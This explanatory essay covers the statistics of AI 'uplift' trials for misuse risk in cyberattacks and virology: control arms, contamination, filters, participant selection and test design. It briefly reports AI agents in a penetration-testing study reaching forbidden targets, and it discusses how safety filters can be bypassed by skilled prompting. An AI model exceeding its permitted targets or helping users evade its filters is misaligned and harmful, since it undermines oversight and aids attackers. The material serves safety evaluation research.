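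Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without AI. The other ten people alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next. Each of these ten served as their own control, so a few talented people could not skew the comparison. But the order was fixed, so participants could foresee their next condition. What they learned from a chatbot on one task could also help them on the next one without it, which would raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller. In one set of 18 questions, only one person attempted each question, so the questions attempted with AI must have differed from those attempted without it.

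The trial's overall figure of 4.16, apparently an odds ratio, is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not specify the statistical model behind it. They describe a logistic model that allows for differences among people and questions, but they do so when discussing their analysis of participants' written comments. Readers therefore cannot tell how much weight each task set carried, or how the calculation combined the ten people who switched conditions with the 47 who did not.

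The results varied greatly between tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. On the 13-hour design task, it was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the control participants did so well on the design task because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so they could read about the method instead of searching for it. A chatbot's advantage in finding information disappears when researchers give that information to both groups.

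Control participants could use ordinary web search and other sources, but no language models. Because Google now places AI-written summaries above its results, they had to search through its "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of the models on their own platform and gave the question sets code names to make cheating harder. They acknowledge that participants could have used a chatbot elsewhere, but consider this unlikely because most people who did the written tasks were hourly staff who worked on site and earned nothing extra for good answers. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the programmers. A few participants also found questions from two of the sets online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one set and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

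In the study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results. On a virology test, for example, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the novices would still have outscored the experts if the experts had had another hour per question.

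### Choosing what the control arm may use

Paskov and colleagues found that uplift researchers use very different controls. Some allow only web search or other tools without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that a control participant always has some technology. For example, programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures what the assistant adds to code completion.

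Suppose 30% of beginners can find the hidden token in a capture-the-flag challenge when they have the web and a new chatbot. The following invented figures show how the uplift depends on what the control arm has:

| Control arm | Success rate in the control arm | Uplift from the new chatbot | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | +25 points | How much do the web and the chatbot add together? |
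| Internet only | 20% | +10 points | How much does the chatbot add to what people can find themselves? |
| Internet and last year's chatbot | 27% | +3 points | How much does the new chatbot add to the old one? |
| Internet and a human expert | 40% | −10 points | Can the chatbot replace a skilled adviser? |

A control arm without any tools is the least useful for judging misuse, because almost anyone who wants to break into a computer can search the web, but it does help researchers find out how hard the task is. An internet-only control comes closest to the baseline in company thresholds that refer to the tools of 2021 or to a world without generative AI. The match is inexact because today's web includes AI-written pages that did not exist in 2021, and people who normally rely on chatbots may be out of practice at searching.

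Last year's AI is the natural control for deciding whether to release a new model, because users who don't get the new model will keep the old one, but it is a poor control for judging how much danger has built up. If five successive models each raise the success rate by three points, every trial will look reassuring even though the total rise is 15 points. One of the interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Detecting such small differences also requires large trials. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so measuring a 3-point effect as precisely, relative to its size, as a 10-point effect takes about 11 times as many people.

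A human expert is the right comparison when expertise is what attackers lack. If novices do as well with a chatbot as with help from a virologist, the shortage of willing virologists offers less protection than before. The result depends on the expert's skill, patience and available time, so researchers have to report these as carefully as the model's version. A chatbot that helps less than an expert can still be harmful. In the invented example, it does worse than the expert but still adds ten points over web search, and many more people have access to a chatbot than to an expert.

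For safety decisions, the most informative design includes both internet-only and older-AI controls in the same trial. Both comparisons then use the same participants and test, which avoids the problem with subtraction in VanLehn's table. This design requires a third arm. A team that can run only two arms should choose the control that matches the decision and report that arm's tools, time limit and success rate in full. The interviewees also want standard sets of control tools for common settings, so that differences between trials would at least be deliberate.

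### When control participants use the treatment

Contamination occurs when members of the control arm use the treatment. It is rare in a drug trial, where control patients usually have no way to obtain the drug, but a control participant in an uplift trial can often open a chatbot on a phone. If AI has the same average effect on everyone who uses it, and access alone changes nothing, then:

observed difference = (a − c) × effect of using AI

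Here, *a* is the share of the AI arm that uses AI, and *c* is the share of the control arm that does. Suppose using AI raises the success rate by 10 points and everyone in the AI arm uses it. If 20% of the control arm secretly uses it too, the observed difference falls to 8 points. This error is dangerous in a safety trial because it makes the model look less helpful than it is.

The formula also applies to people in the AI arm who ignore the tool. At Middlebury, about 70% of the AI arm used AI, and almost nobody in the control arm reported doing so. Dividing the effect of access, 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations), by roughly 0.7 gives Contractor and Reyes's estimate of the effect of use, 10.4 points (0.41 standard deviations). A college deciding whether to allow AI needs the effect of access, because it cannot make students use the tool. The effect of use better represents an attacker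 who has already decided to use a chatbot.

Contamination can hide much more of the effect if the control participants who secretly use the chatbot are those who benefit most from it. Suppose a chatbot enables ten people in every hundred to succeed who would otherwise fail, and makes no difference to the rest. If only those ten people in a control arm of 100 secretly use it, both arms will have the same success rate, and 10% contamination will have hidden the whole effect.

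Removing known cheats from the analysis, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest, can create the opposite error and overstate the uplift. Suppose the true success rates are 30% with AI and 20% without it, and 20 keen members of a 100-person control arm cheat. If eight of them would have succeeded without cheating, removing all 20 leaves 12 successes among 80 people, or 15%. The AI arm still includes its keen members, because nobody knows which of them would have cheated. The apparent uplift is therefore 15 points instead of 10. Researchers do better to report the result with everyone included, then the corrected estimate from the formula, and to treat an analysis without the cheats as a rough check.

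All of this requires knowing roughly how many people cheated. Contractor and Reyes had two supervisors in each room, examined chat logs, and asked students about it afterwards. A commercial detector flagged 6.6% of the control arm's essay text as AI-generated. That figure doesn't measure cheating directly, because it may also reflect false alarms and students whose own style resembles a chatbot's.

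The checks also showed that students in the AI arm were more likely than control students to break the rules during the immediate test, which allowed no outside help. The difference was 5.6 percentage points by the supervisors' records and 9.6 by the students' own reports. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, though that comparison has the weakness just described. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, so its smaller gain is better evidence of learning.

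It is better to prevent control participants from getting a chatbot's help than to correct for it afterwards. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty after the trial so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Separate schedules also limit spillovers, in which control participants pick up a chatbot's advice from other people. Prizes for success make participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat. Longer trials are more realistic but harder to police. Two supervisors can watch a room for an hour, but they can't monitor what participants read at home during an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

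### Updates, filters and training

A drug usually stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI company can change its model partway through, sometimes without announcing it. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed. The team no longer had access to the earlier version.

The harm from updating the model during a trial depends on who gets which version. If the update reaches everyone at the same point in their work, the trial still gives a fair estimate, but of the effect of a changing product. If half the AI arm finishes before an update with a success rate of 25%, and the other half starts after it and reaches 35%, the average of 30% is not the success rate of either version. If control participants mostly took part early and AI participants late, any other change over those months, such as better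 instructions from the staff, would also look like an effect of AI. Researchers can guard against this by running both arms at the same time throughout the trial and recording the date and model version of every session. The best protection is a promise from the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends.

Zhang and colleagues disclosed that they changed their treatment during the trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, the researchers made it available immediately, as it would have been to a real attacker. They report that only 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant impact on the results. With 57 participants, 11% is about six people, too few to show that the new model made no difference.

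The treatment also depends on whether the AI system's safety filters, which make it refuse or block certain requests, are on. A trial with the filters on estimates what an ordinary customer could achieve, while one with them off estimates what someone could achieve after getting around them or obtaining a copy of the model without them. If a trial with the filters on shows no uplift, the model may be unable to help, or it may be able to help a great deal but the filters prevent it. A developer has to run a trial with the filters off to learn which is true and whether its model needs protection.

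Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trual used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of those in the AI condition gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards in their written comments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the participants were answering test questions, and filters may react differently to someone who openly plans an attack. The filters did matter when models attempted the 13-hour design task alone, because two of the four models refused most or all of the requests. Each refusal scored zero, so the models' average on that task reflects how often they refused as well as their ability.

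The last part of the treatment is the user's skill with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.253. On another set of laboratory questions, the corresponding scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answers, although they had no way of knowing in advance which model that was. Training might close some of this gap. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice.

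Experiments in education suggest that guidance can matter as much as access. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners to use the same AI tool in different ways, for example by having it withhold answers. In four of them, learners steered towards working with the AI, instead of letting it do the work, scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. Those tests measured learning, though, and a habit that improves learning may not improve work done with the tool. At Middlebury, the few students who mainly had AI write for them produced essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control arm's. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control arm's. These students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that their approach caused the difference. It does suggest that training for an uplift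 trial should aim at good results with the tool.

Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI beforehand and balance it between the arms, or they can train everyone in the AI arm to a common standard. A two-hour lesson on chatbots will probably include general advice about breaking a problem into parts and checking each one, which would also help people without a chatbot. If only the AI arm attends, researchers will attribute the lesson's effect to the model, the same problem that made Bloom's result so hard to interpret. Giving the control arm an equally long lesson on web search largely solves this. With enough participants, researchers can also leave half of each arm untrained to measure how much of the uplift depends on knowing how to use the tool.

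## Who took part and whom they stand for

Two trials that give their arms identical tools can still report different effects because they recruited different people. Some of the difference may be real, since a chatbot may help students more than it helps professionals. But some of it can come from arithmetic alone, as Simpson shows with a simulated school.

### The same gain in every ability set

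Simpson's simulation sorts a year group into four ability sets by an earlier test. Scores on the earlier test correlate with scores on the study's own test at r = 0.7 (1 would mean perfect prediction). An intervention then raises every pupil's score by the same amount. Across 10,000 simulated studies, d averages about 0.5 for the whole year group, about 0.65 for the top or bottom set alone, and about 0.7 for either middle set alone.

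The pupils in the middle sets gained no more than anyone else, but range restriction inflates their d the most because their scores have the smallest standard deviation. The inflation is greater when the earlier test predicts later scores better. British pupils' mathematics scores at 14 correlate at about 0.85 with their public examination results at 16. At that correlation, the effect size in a study of a middle set would be about 75% larger than in a study of the whole year group.

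Researchers can correct for this, and Simpson cites work by Thorndike from 1949 on how to do so. For selection on a single score, the correction is:

d in the whole population = d in the sample × √(1 − r²(1 − u²))

Here r is the correlation between the selection score and the outcome in the whole population, and u is the selection score's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. The selection score accounts for a share r² of the variance in the outcome, and selection shrinks only that share. In the top quarter of a normal distribution, u is about 0.49, so the square root is 0.79 and Simpson's 0.65 becomes 0.52. In a middle quarter, u is about 0.19, and 0.7 becomes 0.51.

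Reviewers rarely know r and u. The original researchers had no reason to report them, because range restriction doesn't affect whether an intervention worked in their sample. Often no selection score exists. For example, one of the feedback studies Simpson lists studied an ice hockey team with a losing record and left out its best players.

Ignoring range restriction can produce false findings about who benefits. In a 2010 review of computers in mathematics teaching, Li and Ma found larger effect sizes in studies of pupils with special needs than in studies of general classes, and concluded that technology helped those pupils more. Simpson objects that they did not consider range restriction, which could have produced the larger effect sizes even if both groups gained the same number of marks. Li and Ma may still be right, but they would have needed raw gains on a common test to show it.

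Uplift trials that recruit only novices deliberately restrict the range of skill. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers sometimes choose a more selective sample because its members vary less. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it also enlarges d, which is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation. A difference in percentage points involves no such division, but an odds ratio, like d, can be larger when participants resemble each other, as the earlier example of a mixed group showed. Correcting a d from an uplift trial would require the spread of skill among everyone who might attempt an attack, and nobody has tested those people.

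### The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to find out how uplift in hacking varies with skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial had 157 participants in different skill tiers, including novices and "technical" participants. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

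Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that make up a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a chatbot. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants had eight hours and that AI agents solved each of the challenges in under an hour.

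A trial of this size can barely distinguish a gain of 18 points from a gain of 5. Suppose, for illustration, that the 157 participants were split evenly between novices and technical participants, and that AI raised the completion rate from 40% to 58% for novices and from 90% to 95% for technical participants. With about 39 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from −4 to +40 points for the novices' gain and from −7 to +17 for the technical participants' gain. The interval for the 13-point gap between the two gains would be wider, from −12 to +38, because the gap combines the chance errors of all four groups. At these rates, RAND would have needed about 570 participants for the interval around a 13-point gap to exclude zero. Aguirre and colleagues fairly describe their evidence of higher uplift among novices as "limited".

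The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Differences in who reached the later questions could also explain some of the pattern. If AI helps weaker novices get past the early questions, the novices who reach question five will be weaker on average in the AI arm than in the control arm. The two arms could then have equal success rates on question five even if AI helped every novice who reached it. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the success rate on question five among all novices in each arm, including those who never reached it.

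Real attackers may get help from AI later in an attack, since someone who already knows how to begin one has little use for onboarding. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The sample covers only people whom the company caught and whose techniques it could assess.

Safety filters also affected the RAND result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of the AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. The extra prompting used up part of their eight hours.

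### Speed among the people who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These results were not statistically significant. Their main weakness, which a larger trial would not have fixed, is that they compare only people who finished. AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in the two arms may differ even though random assignment makes the arms alike at the start.

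An invented trial with 100 people in each arm and an eight-hour limit shows how far this can mislead:

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strong participants | Finish in 3 hours | Finish in 2 hours |
| 20 middling participants | Do not finish | Finish in 6 hours |
| 60 weak participants | Do not finish | Do not finish |
| Average time among finishers | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.4 hours |

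AI helps 40 people here and slows nobody down, yet the finishers in the AI arm take an hour longer on average. The RAND ratios could therefore understate how much AI speeds people up. They could also overstate it if a chatbot's wrong answers made slow workers give up, because only the quick ones would remain among the AI arm's finishers.

An effect on finishing time is defined only for people who would finish both with AI and without it, and researchers cannot identify those people. They can instead count every participant, as in the last row of the table, or report the share of each arm that had finished by each hour. Both methods preserve the randomised comparison.

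### Does AI help the less skilled more?

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the novices' larger gains may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers by helping the weaker ones more. Studies of ordinary work have often found this pattern. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which AI improved everyone's performance, but improved that of less educated participants more. On a follow-up task without AI, less educated participants who had previously had access scored only about 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had learned a little from using it.

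*Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that AI narrowed gaps between users when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or when its output was reliably good. Inexperienced online sales agents, for example, gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. AI widened gaps or did harm when users had to judge for themselves what to accept. Consultants who used it on a task beyond the model's ability were less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants who worked without it.

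Hacking has features of both situations. A beginner lacks expertise that the model has, and often finds out quickly whether a suggested command works. But a beginner would have trouble noticing that the model has spent three hours on a hopeless approach. Findings about sales agents are therefore weak evidence that novices will gain most in cyber trials.

Even a perfectly measured gain of 18 points against 5 would not settle the matter, because the comparison depends on the scale. The invented completion rates from above give:

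| Scale | Novices, 40% to 58% | Technical participants, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 18 points | 5 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| Reduction in failures | 30% | 50% |

The novices' success rate rose by far more percentage points, but the odds of success rose by about the same factor in both groups, and the technical participants cut their failure rate by a larger proportion. A group that starts at 90% also cannot gain more than ten points, however good the tool. Points are the right scale for counting extra successful attacks, but the novices' larger gain on that scale does not show that AI is more useful to unskilled people in general.

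Weaker performers may also gain more because they use the tool more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment among customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used the AI tool 39.3% of the time, and the highest-rated fifth 18.3%. If using the tool improved everyone's work by ten points, access to it would raise the average by 3.9 points in the bottom group and 1.8 in the top one, entirely because the top agents used it less. Even the highest-rated agents had less than a year's experience.

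"Novice" also means different things in different trials. For a test of its Llama 3 model, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security. It classed the other 31 as novices, although they were technical staff and some might have counted as technical participants at RAND. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model. Because the hour with the model always came second, any benefit from practice counted as uplift. Beginners probably learn more than experts from an hour's practice, so this design could make even a useless model appear to narrow the gap between them.

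Skilled people can gain a lot from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. After eight hours of testing, the average score was 66 with AI and 27 without it, and the participant with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. This doesn't contradict RAND's small gain among technical participants, since the tools, tasks and scoring all differed, but it is a reason not to assume that experienced people have little to gain.

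### Teams that chose to use AI

Competitions supply far more participants than trials, but they don't randomly assign them to groups. *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, an article by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compares teams with and without AI agents in a capture-the-flag contest. According to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The contest had 36 challenges and lasted three days.

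The company reports that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.7 times in the top 5%, so AI narrowed the gap in solve rate between stronger and weaker teams. Mitchell's headline is based on speed, where the gap widened because lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower while elite AI teams completed challenges much faster.

Neither result shows how AI affected a given team, because teams that brought working AI agents may already have been more skilled or better prepared. The tiers also appear to be based on the teams' results in the same contest. If so, comparing teams within a tier has the same flaw as comparing finishers, since AI may have moved some teams from one tier to another.

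The shrinking ratio at the top is weak evidence of levelling even apart from this. Suppose human-only teams solved 10% of challenges overall and AI teams 32%, while among the top 5% of teams the figures were 50% and 85%. Those rates give Hack The Box's ratios of 3.2 and 1.7, but the gap between AI and human-only teams is larger at the top, at 35 percentage points compared with 22 overall. The competition data can suggest what to test, such as whether weak teams lose time following an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without progress. The RAND trial is much smaller, but it assigned access to AI at random.

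### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers cannot recruit the people who matter most in a misuse trial. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed use students, professionals or subject experts instead, often recruiting them through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Cost restricts the choice even in harmless fields. One interviewee who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

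Volunteers have less reason to persist than attackers. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan, about $150, for completing the study. Someone on a flat fee loses little by giving up on a hard problem, while a criminal who expects a large ransom may keep trying. If AI produced the onboarding gains in the RAND trial partly by keeping novices motivated, it would help an already determined attacker less, and the trial's estimate would apply better to a curious beginner.

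Attackers can also take longer than eight hours. If 40% of people succeed in a day without AI and 58% with it, but 80% of both groups would succeed within a month, AI saves patient attackers time but doesn't increase their number. Some people may also need weeks with a chatbot before they can do anything they couldn't do alone. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a one-day trial, but they could learn more by giving some participants much longer and tracking when each group stops improving.

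Professional testers also follow rules that criminals ignore. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 times that participants intervened in their AI agent's work, and about a fifth of those interventions restricted or stopped the agent. Some were good tactics, such as abandoning a slow approach, but others kept the agent away from systems that participants had no permission to test. Even so, 15 of the 20 people with AI tested at least one forbidden target, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. An attacker would not have spent time keeping the agent to permitted targets, but would have had to spend time avoiding detection, which volunteers on a practice network do not need to do.

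Many attackers work in groups, and uplift for a group can differ from uplift for its members. In Yu and colleagues' study, people with AI found an average of 15.3 security weaknesses each, against 5.6 for people without it, a ratio of 2.7. When duplicates within each arm are counted once, the AI arm found 104 weaknesses and the control arm found 62, a ratio of 1.7. The participants with AI tended to find the same weaknesses, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same entry point. The control arm found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, one of them critical.

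Similar approaches also make a group's members more likely to fail together. If each person with AI had an independent 65% chance of reaching the internal network, a three-person team would have a 96% chance that at least one member reached it. If all three asked the same model and followed the same advice, the team's chance could be close to one person's 65%. To learn about teams, researchers have to assign whole teams to the trial's arms, and the precision of the result then depends on the number of teams rather than the number of people.

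### Skill with AI

A participant can know a lot about hacking and little about chatbots, or the reverse. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest in which all could use an AI assistant. Among those with little security expertise but high AI expertise, 64% earned middling or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. Two of the three people with good security knowledge but little AI expertise also solved at most one.

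These comparisons have no control arm, and the measure of AI expertise is weak. Participants reported how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, so people who scored highly had also practised security. The chat logs provide better evidence that skill with the tool matters. Users with more AI expertise applied recognised prompting techniques more often and succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for users with less expertise. The least successful teams often pasted in the whole challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time.

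Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting, more than the model's reasoning, held participants back. The best autonomous agent built on the same models would have come second in the contest, which supports this conclusion. But the strongest agents could also install tools and run commands on their own, so better prompting may not explain all of their advantage.

Refusals also depended on the user. Novice AI users accounted for 91% of the cases in which the assistant's safety restrictions interfered. One participant, for instance, asked outright for a target's social security number. A trial of mostly inexperienced users may therefore make a model's filters look more effective than they would be against someone skilled at phrasing requests.

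One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguishes how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they could use it a few years after a model's launch, once they have had practice. People often confuse the two, but safety decisions usually depend on the second. Trials can approximate it by recruiting people who already use AI heavily. If researchers also balance the arms at each level of AI experience, a rise in uplift from one level to the next gives a rough idea of where average uplift is heading. The idea is only rough because people who took up AI early may differ from those who will learn it later.

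### The average participant and the most capable few

The penetration testers' scores show how much an average can leave out:

| Yu and colleagues' results | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | 4.3 |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 0.85 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4.3 |

AI more than quadrupled the typical score, but the highest score came from someone without it. This doesn't show that AI holds back the best testers, because the highest score in each arm comes from one person, and chance decided which arm the strongest tester joined. The top scorer might have done better or worse with AI.

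The participants who reached the internal network found weaknesses in about eight machines or other assets each, whether or not they had AI. AI may still have helped its users considerably after they got in, by bringing ordinary testers level with exceptional ones. The 13 who got in with AI probably include several who would have failed without it, while the three who got in without AI are likely to be exceptional.

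The relevant row of the table depends on the threat. For crimes that many moderately skilled people could commit, such as extorting money from small firms, the important figure is the share of people who get in. For an attack that only a handful of experts could attempt, the average of a mixed sample is of little use, and even a trial that recruits experienced people may include few such experts. Only six of Yu and colleagues' 40 participants had the highest level of experience, three in each arm.

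Comparing three people with three others is close to useless, because differences between individuals would hide any effect of the tool. A better design for experts is to have each person attempt many comparable challenges, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Meta's study was similar but used a fixed order, so improvement from practice could be mistaken for uplift.

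## Tests that are too hard, too easy or fitted to the treatment

Even when researchers recruit suitable people and give the control arm the right tools, the size of the effect they find depends on the test. Simpson illustrates this with another pair of farmers, whose fertiliser works only on beans that grow in direct sunlight. One farmer measures the beans that are easiest to reach, which are mostly in the sun, while the other measures beans from all over the plant. The first farmer will report a larger effect, although both used the same fertiliser on similar plants.

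### Tests close to what was taught

If lessons raise pupils' algebra marks by 20 percentage points and improve nothing else, an algebra test will show a gain of 20 points, while a general mathematics examination that is one-quarter algebra will show a gain of 5. Either test may be right, depending on what the researchers want to know, but the larger gain is no reason to rank the first result above the second.

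In a review of teaching in critical thinking, Abrami and colleagues found an average d of 0.24 across 91 effects measured with standard tests and 0.53 across 70 effects measured with other tests. Simpson found 14 reviews behind the Education Endowment Foundation's toolkit that compare the two kinds of test, and only two reported larger effects on standard tests. On average, effects were just under 40% larger on non-standard tests. Rossiter and colleagues cite a study of high-income countries in which effects were roughly twice as large on tests designed by the researchers as on independent tests.

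Researchers who write their own tests may also run smaller or better-supervised studies, so the test may not explain the whole gap. Comparing results within a single trial avoids this problem. In a literacy project in northern Uganda, the effect ranged from 0.14 standard deviations for the presentation of a written story to 1.31 for writing one's given name. The children and the teaching were the same for both results, so a report could have called the programme weak or spectacular depending on which it presented first.

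The choice of test also varies by topic, which distorts league tables. Of 68 effects in two reviews of feedback, only 9 came from standard tests, compared with 37 of 39 in two reviews of early-years programmes. This gives feedback a second advantage, on top of the weaker control groups its researchers can use.

In an uplift trial, the test closest to the treatment is one made up of work chatbots do well, such as answering written questions. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' scores on a written virology test more than fivefold. No task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed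 a gain nearly as large. The two studies also differed in their participants, models and scoring, so the contrast doesn't measure how much the written format contributed.

The algebra example carries over only partly, because an exam score is the sum of its marks, whereas the chance of completing an attack is the product of the pass rates at each stage. Suppose a job has four stages, and anyone who fails one stage fails the whole job. Half of all people pass each of the first three stages, and AI raises the pass rate at the fourth from 25% to 50%. A trial of the fourth stage alone would find a gain of 25 points and a risk ratio of 2. For the whole job, the success rate rises from 3.1% to 6.3%, a gain of only 3 points but the same risk ratio. A test of one stage can therefore give the right ratio for the whole job while greatly overstating the gain in points. The ratio is right only if the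 people who pass the fourth stage because of AI do as well as everyone else at the other three, and people who needed help with one stage may well struggle with the rest.

### Why longer tests give larger effects

A test with more questions usually gives a larger d, even if the treatment adds the same number of marks to each question. Luck on individual questions tends to cancel out over a long test, so people's average scores spread out less. The standard deviation shrinks, and d grows. If r is the correlation between people's marks on any two questions within an arm, a test of k equally difficult questions gives:

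d on k questions = d on one question × √[ k / (1 + (k − 1)r) ]

When the answers are unrelated (r = 0), a test with four questions gives twice the d of a test with one. Answers from the same person usually resemble each other, which reduces the gain from adding questions. With r at 0.3, four questions raise d by 45% and twenty raise it by 73%, and no test, however long, can raise it by more than 83%. Test length can differ widely between real studies. Simpson examined a review of feedback that combined a study using 15 multiple-choice questions with another using 300 arithmetic tasks.

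Longer tests are good practice within a single trial because they make a real effect easier to detect. But comparing the resulting d with one from a shorter test is misleading. If one team gives each participant a single capture-the-flag challenge and another gives twenty, the second team will report a larger d for the same chatbot. The average gain in percentage points per challenge does not depend on the number of challenges, so it is the better figure to compare.

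### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that almost everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that almost everyone passes. Either can hide a real difference. To see how much, suppose ability follows a normal distribution and AI raises everyone's ability by half a standard deviation. Participants pass a task if their ability exceeds a fixed level. That level is two standard deviations above the unaided average for a very hard task, equal to that average for a medium one, and 1.5 standard deviations below it for an easy one.

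| | Very hard task | Middling task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 2.3% | 50% | 93.3% |
| Success with AI | 6.7% | 69% | 97.7% |
| Difference | 4.4 points | 19 points | 4.4 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Failure ratio | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| People needed per arm | 340 | 100 | 340 |

The last row gives the approximate number of people a trial would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power). If researchers could measure ability itself instead of passes and failures, about 63 people per arm would be enough.

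AI helped everyone by the same amount on all three tasks, but the risk ratio is largest on the very hard task and the difference in success rates is largest on the middling one. A reader who saw only one of these measures would wrongly think AI was more useful on one task than on the others. On the very hard task, everyone in the AI arm has improved, but more than 93 in 100 still fail. With about 76 people in each arm, researchers would expect roughly two successes without AI and five with it. In about one such trial in eight, the AI arm would have no more successes than the control arm.

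The model assumes that AI helps strong and weak participants equally. A chatbot that helped only with the basics would also produce few extra successes on a very hard task, but the small difference would then be real. The pass rate on one hard task can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need easier tasks or scores for partial progress.

Floors can also inflate effects when researchers use d. Rossiter and colleagues simulated children whose true reading ability improved by one standard deviation, then measured the gain with two tests. One counted the words children read per minute, and the other placed each child on one of four levels, from not knowing letters to reading a short paragraph.

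| Measured effect of the same true gain (1.00) | Stronger readers | Weaker readers |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Four-level scale | 0.35 | 1.11 |

Most of the stronger readers were already at the top of the four-level scale, so their scores could not rise. Most of the weaker readers scored close to zero on the speed test. This floor effect hid some of their progress, which made the raw effect too small, but it also made the control group's standard deviation so small that the standardised effect, d, came out almost 50% too large.

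A test that is too hard can miss much of the progress children make, as results from an Indian programme show. Of 1,725 children who could not identify letters at the start, 810 had learned letters by the end, 311 could read words and 310 could read at least a short paragraph. A test of reading speed would have detected progress only in the last group.

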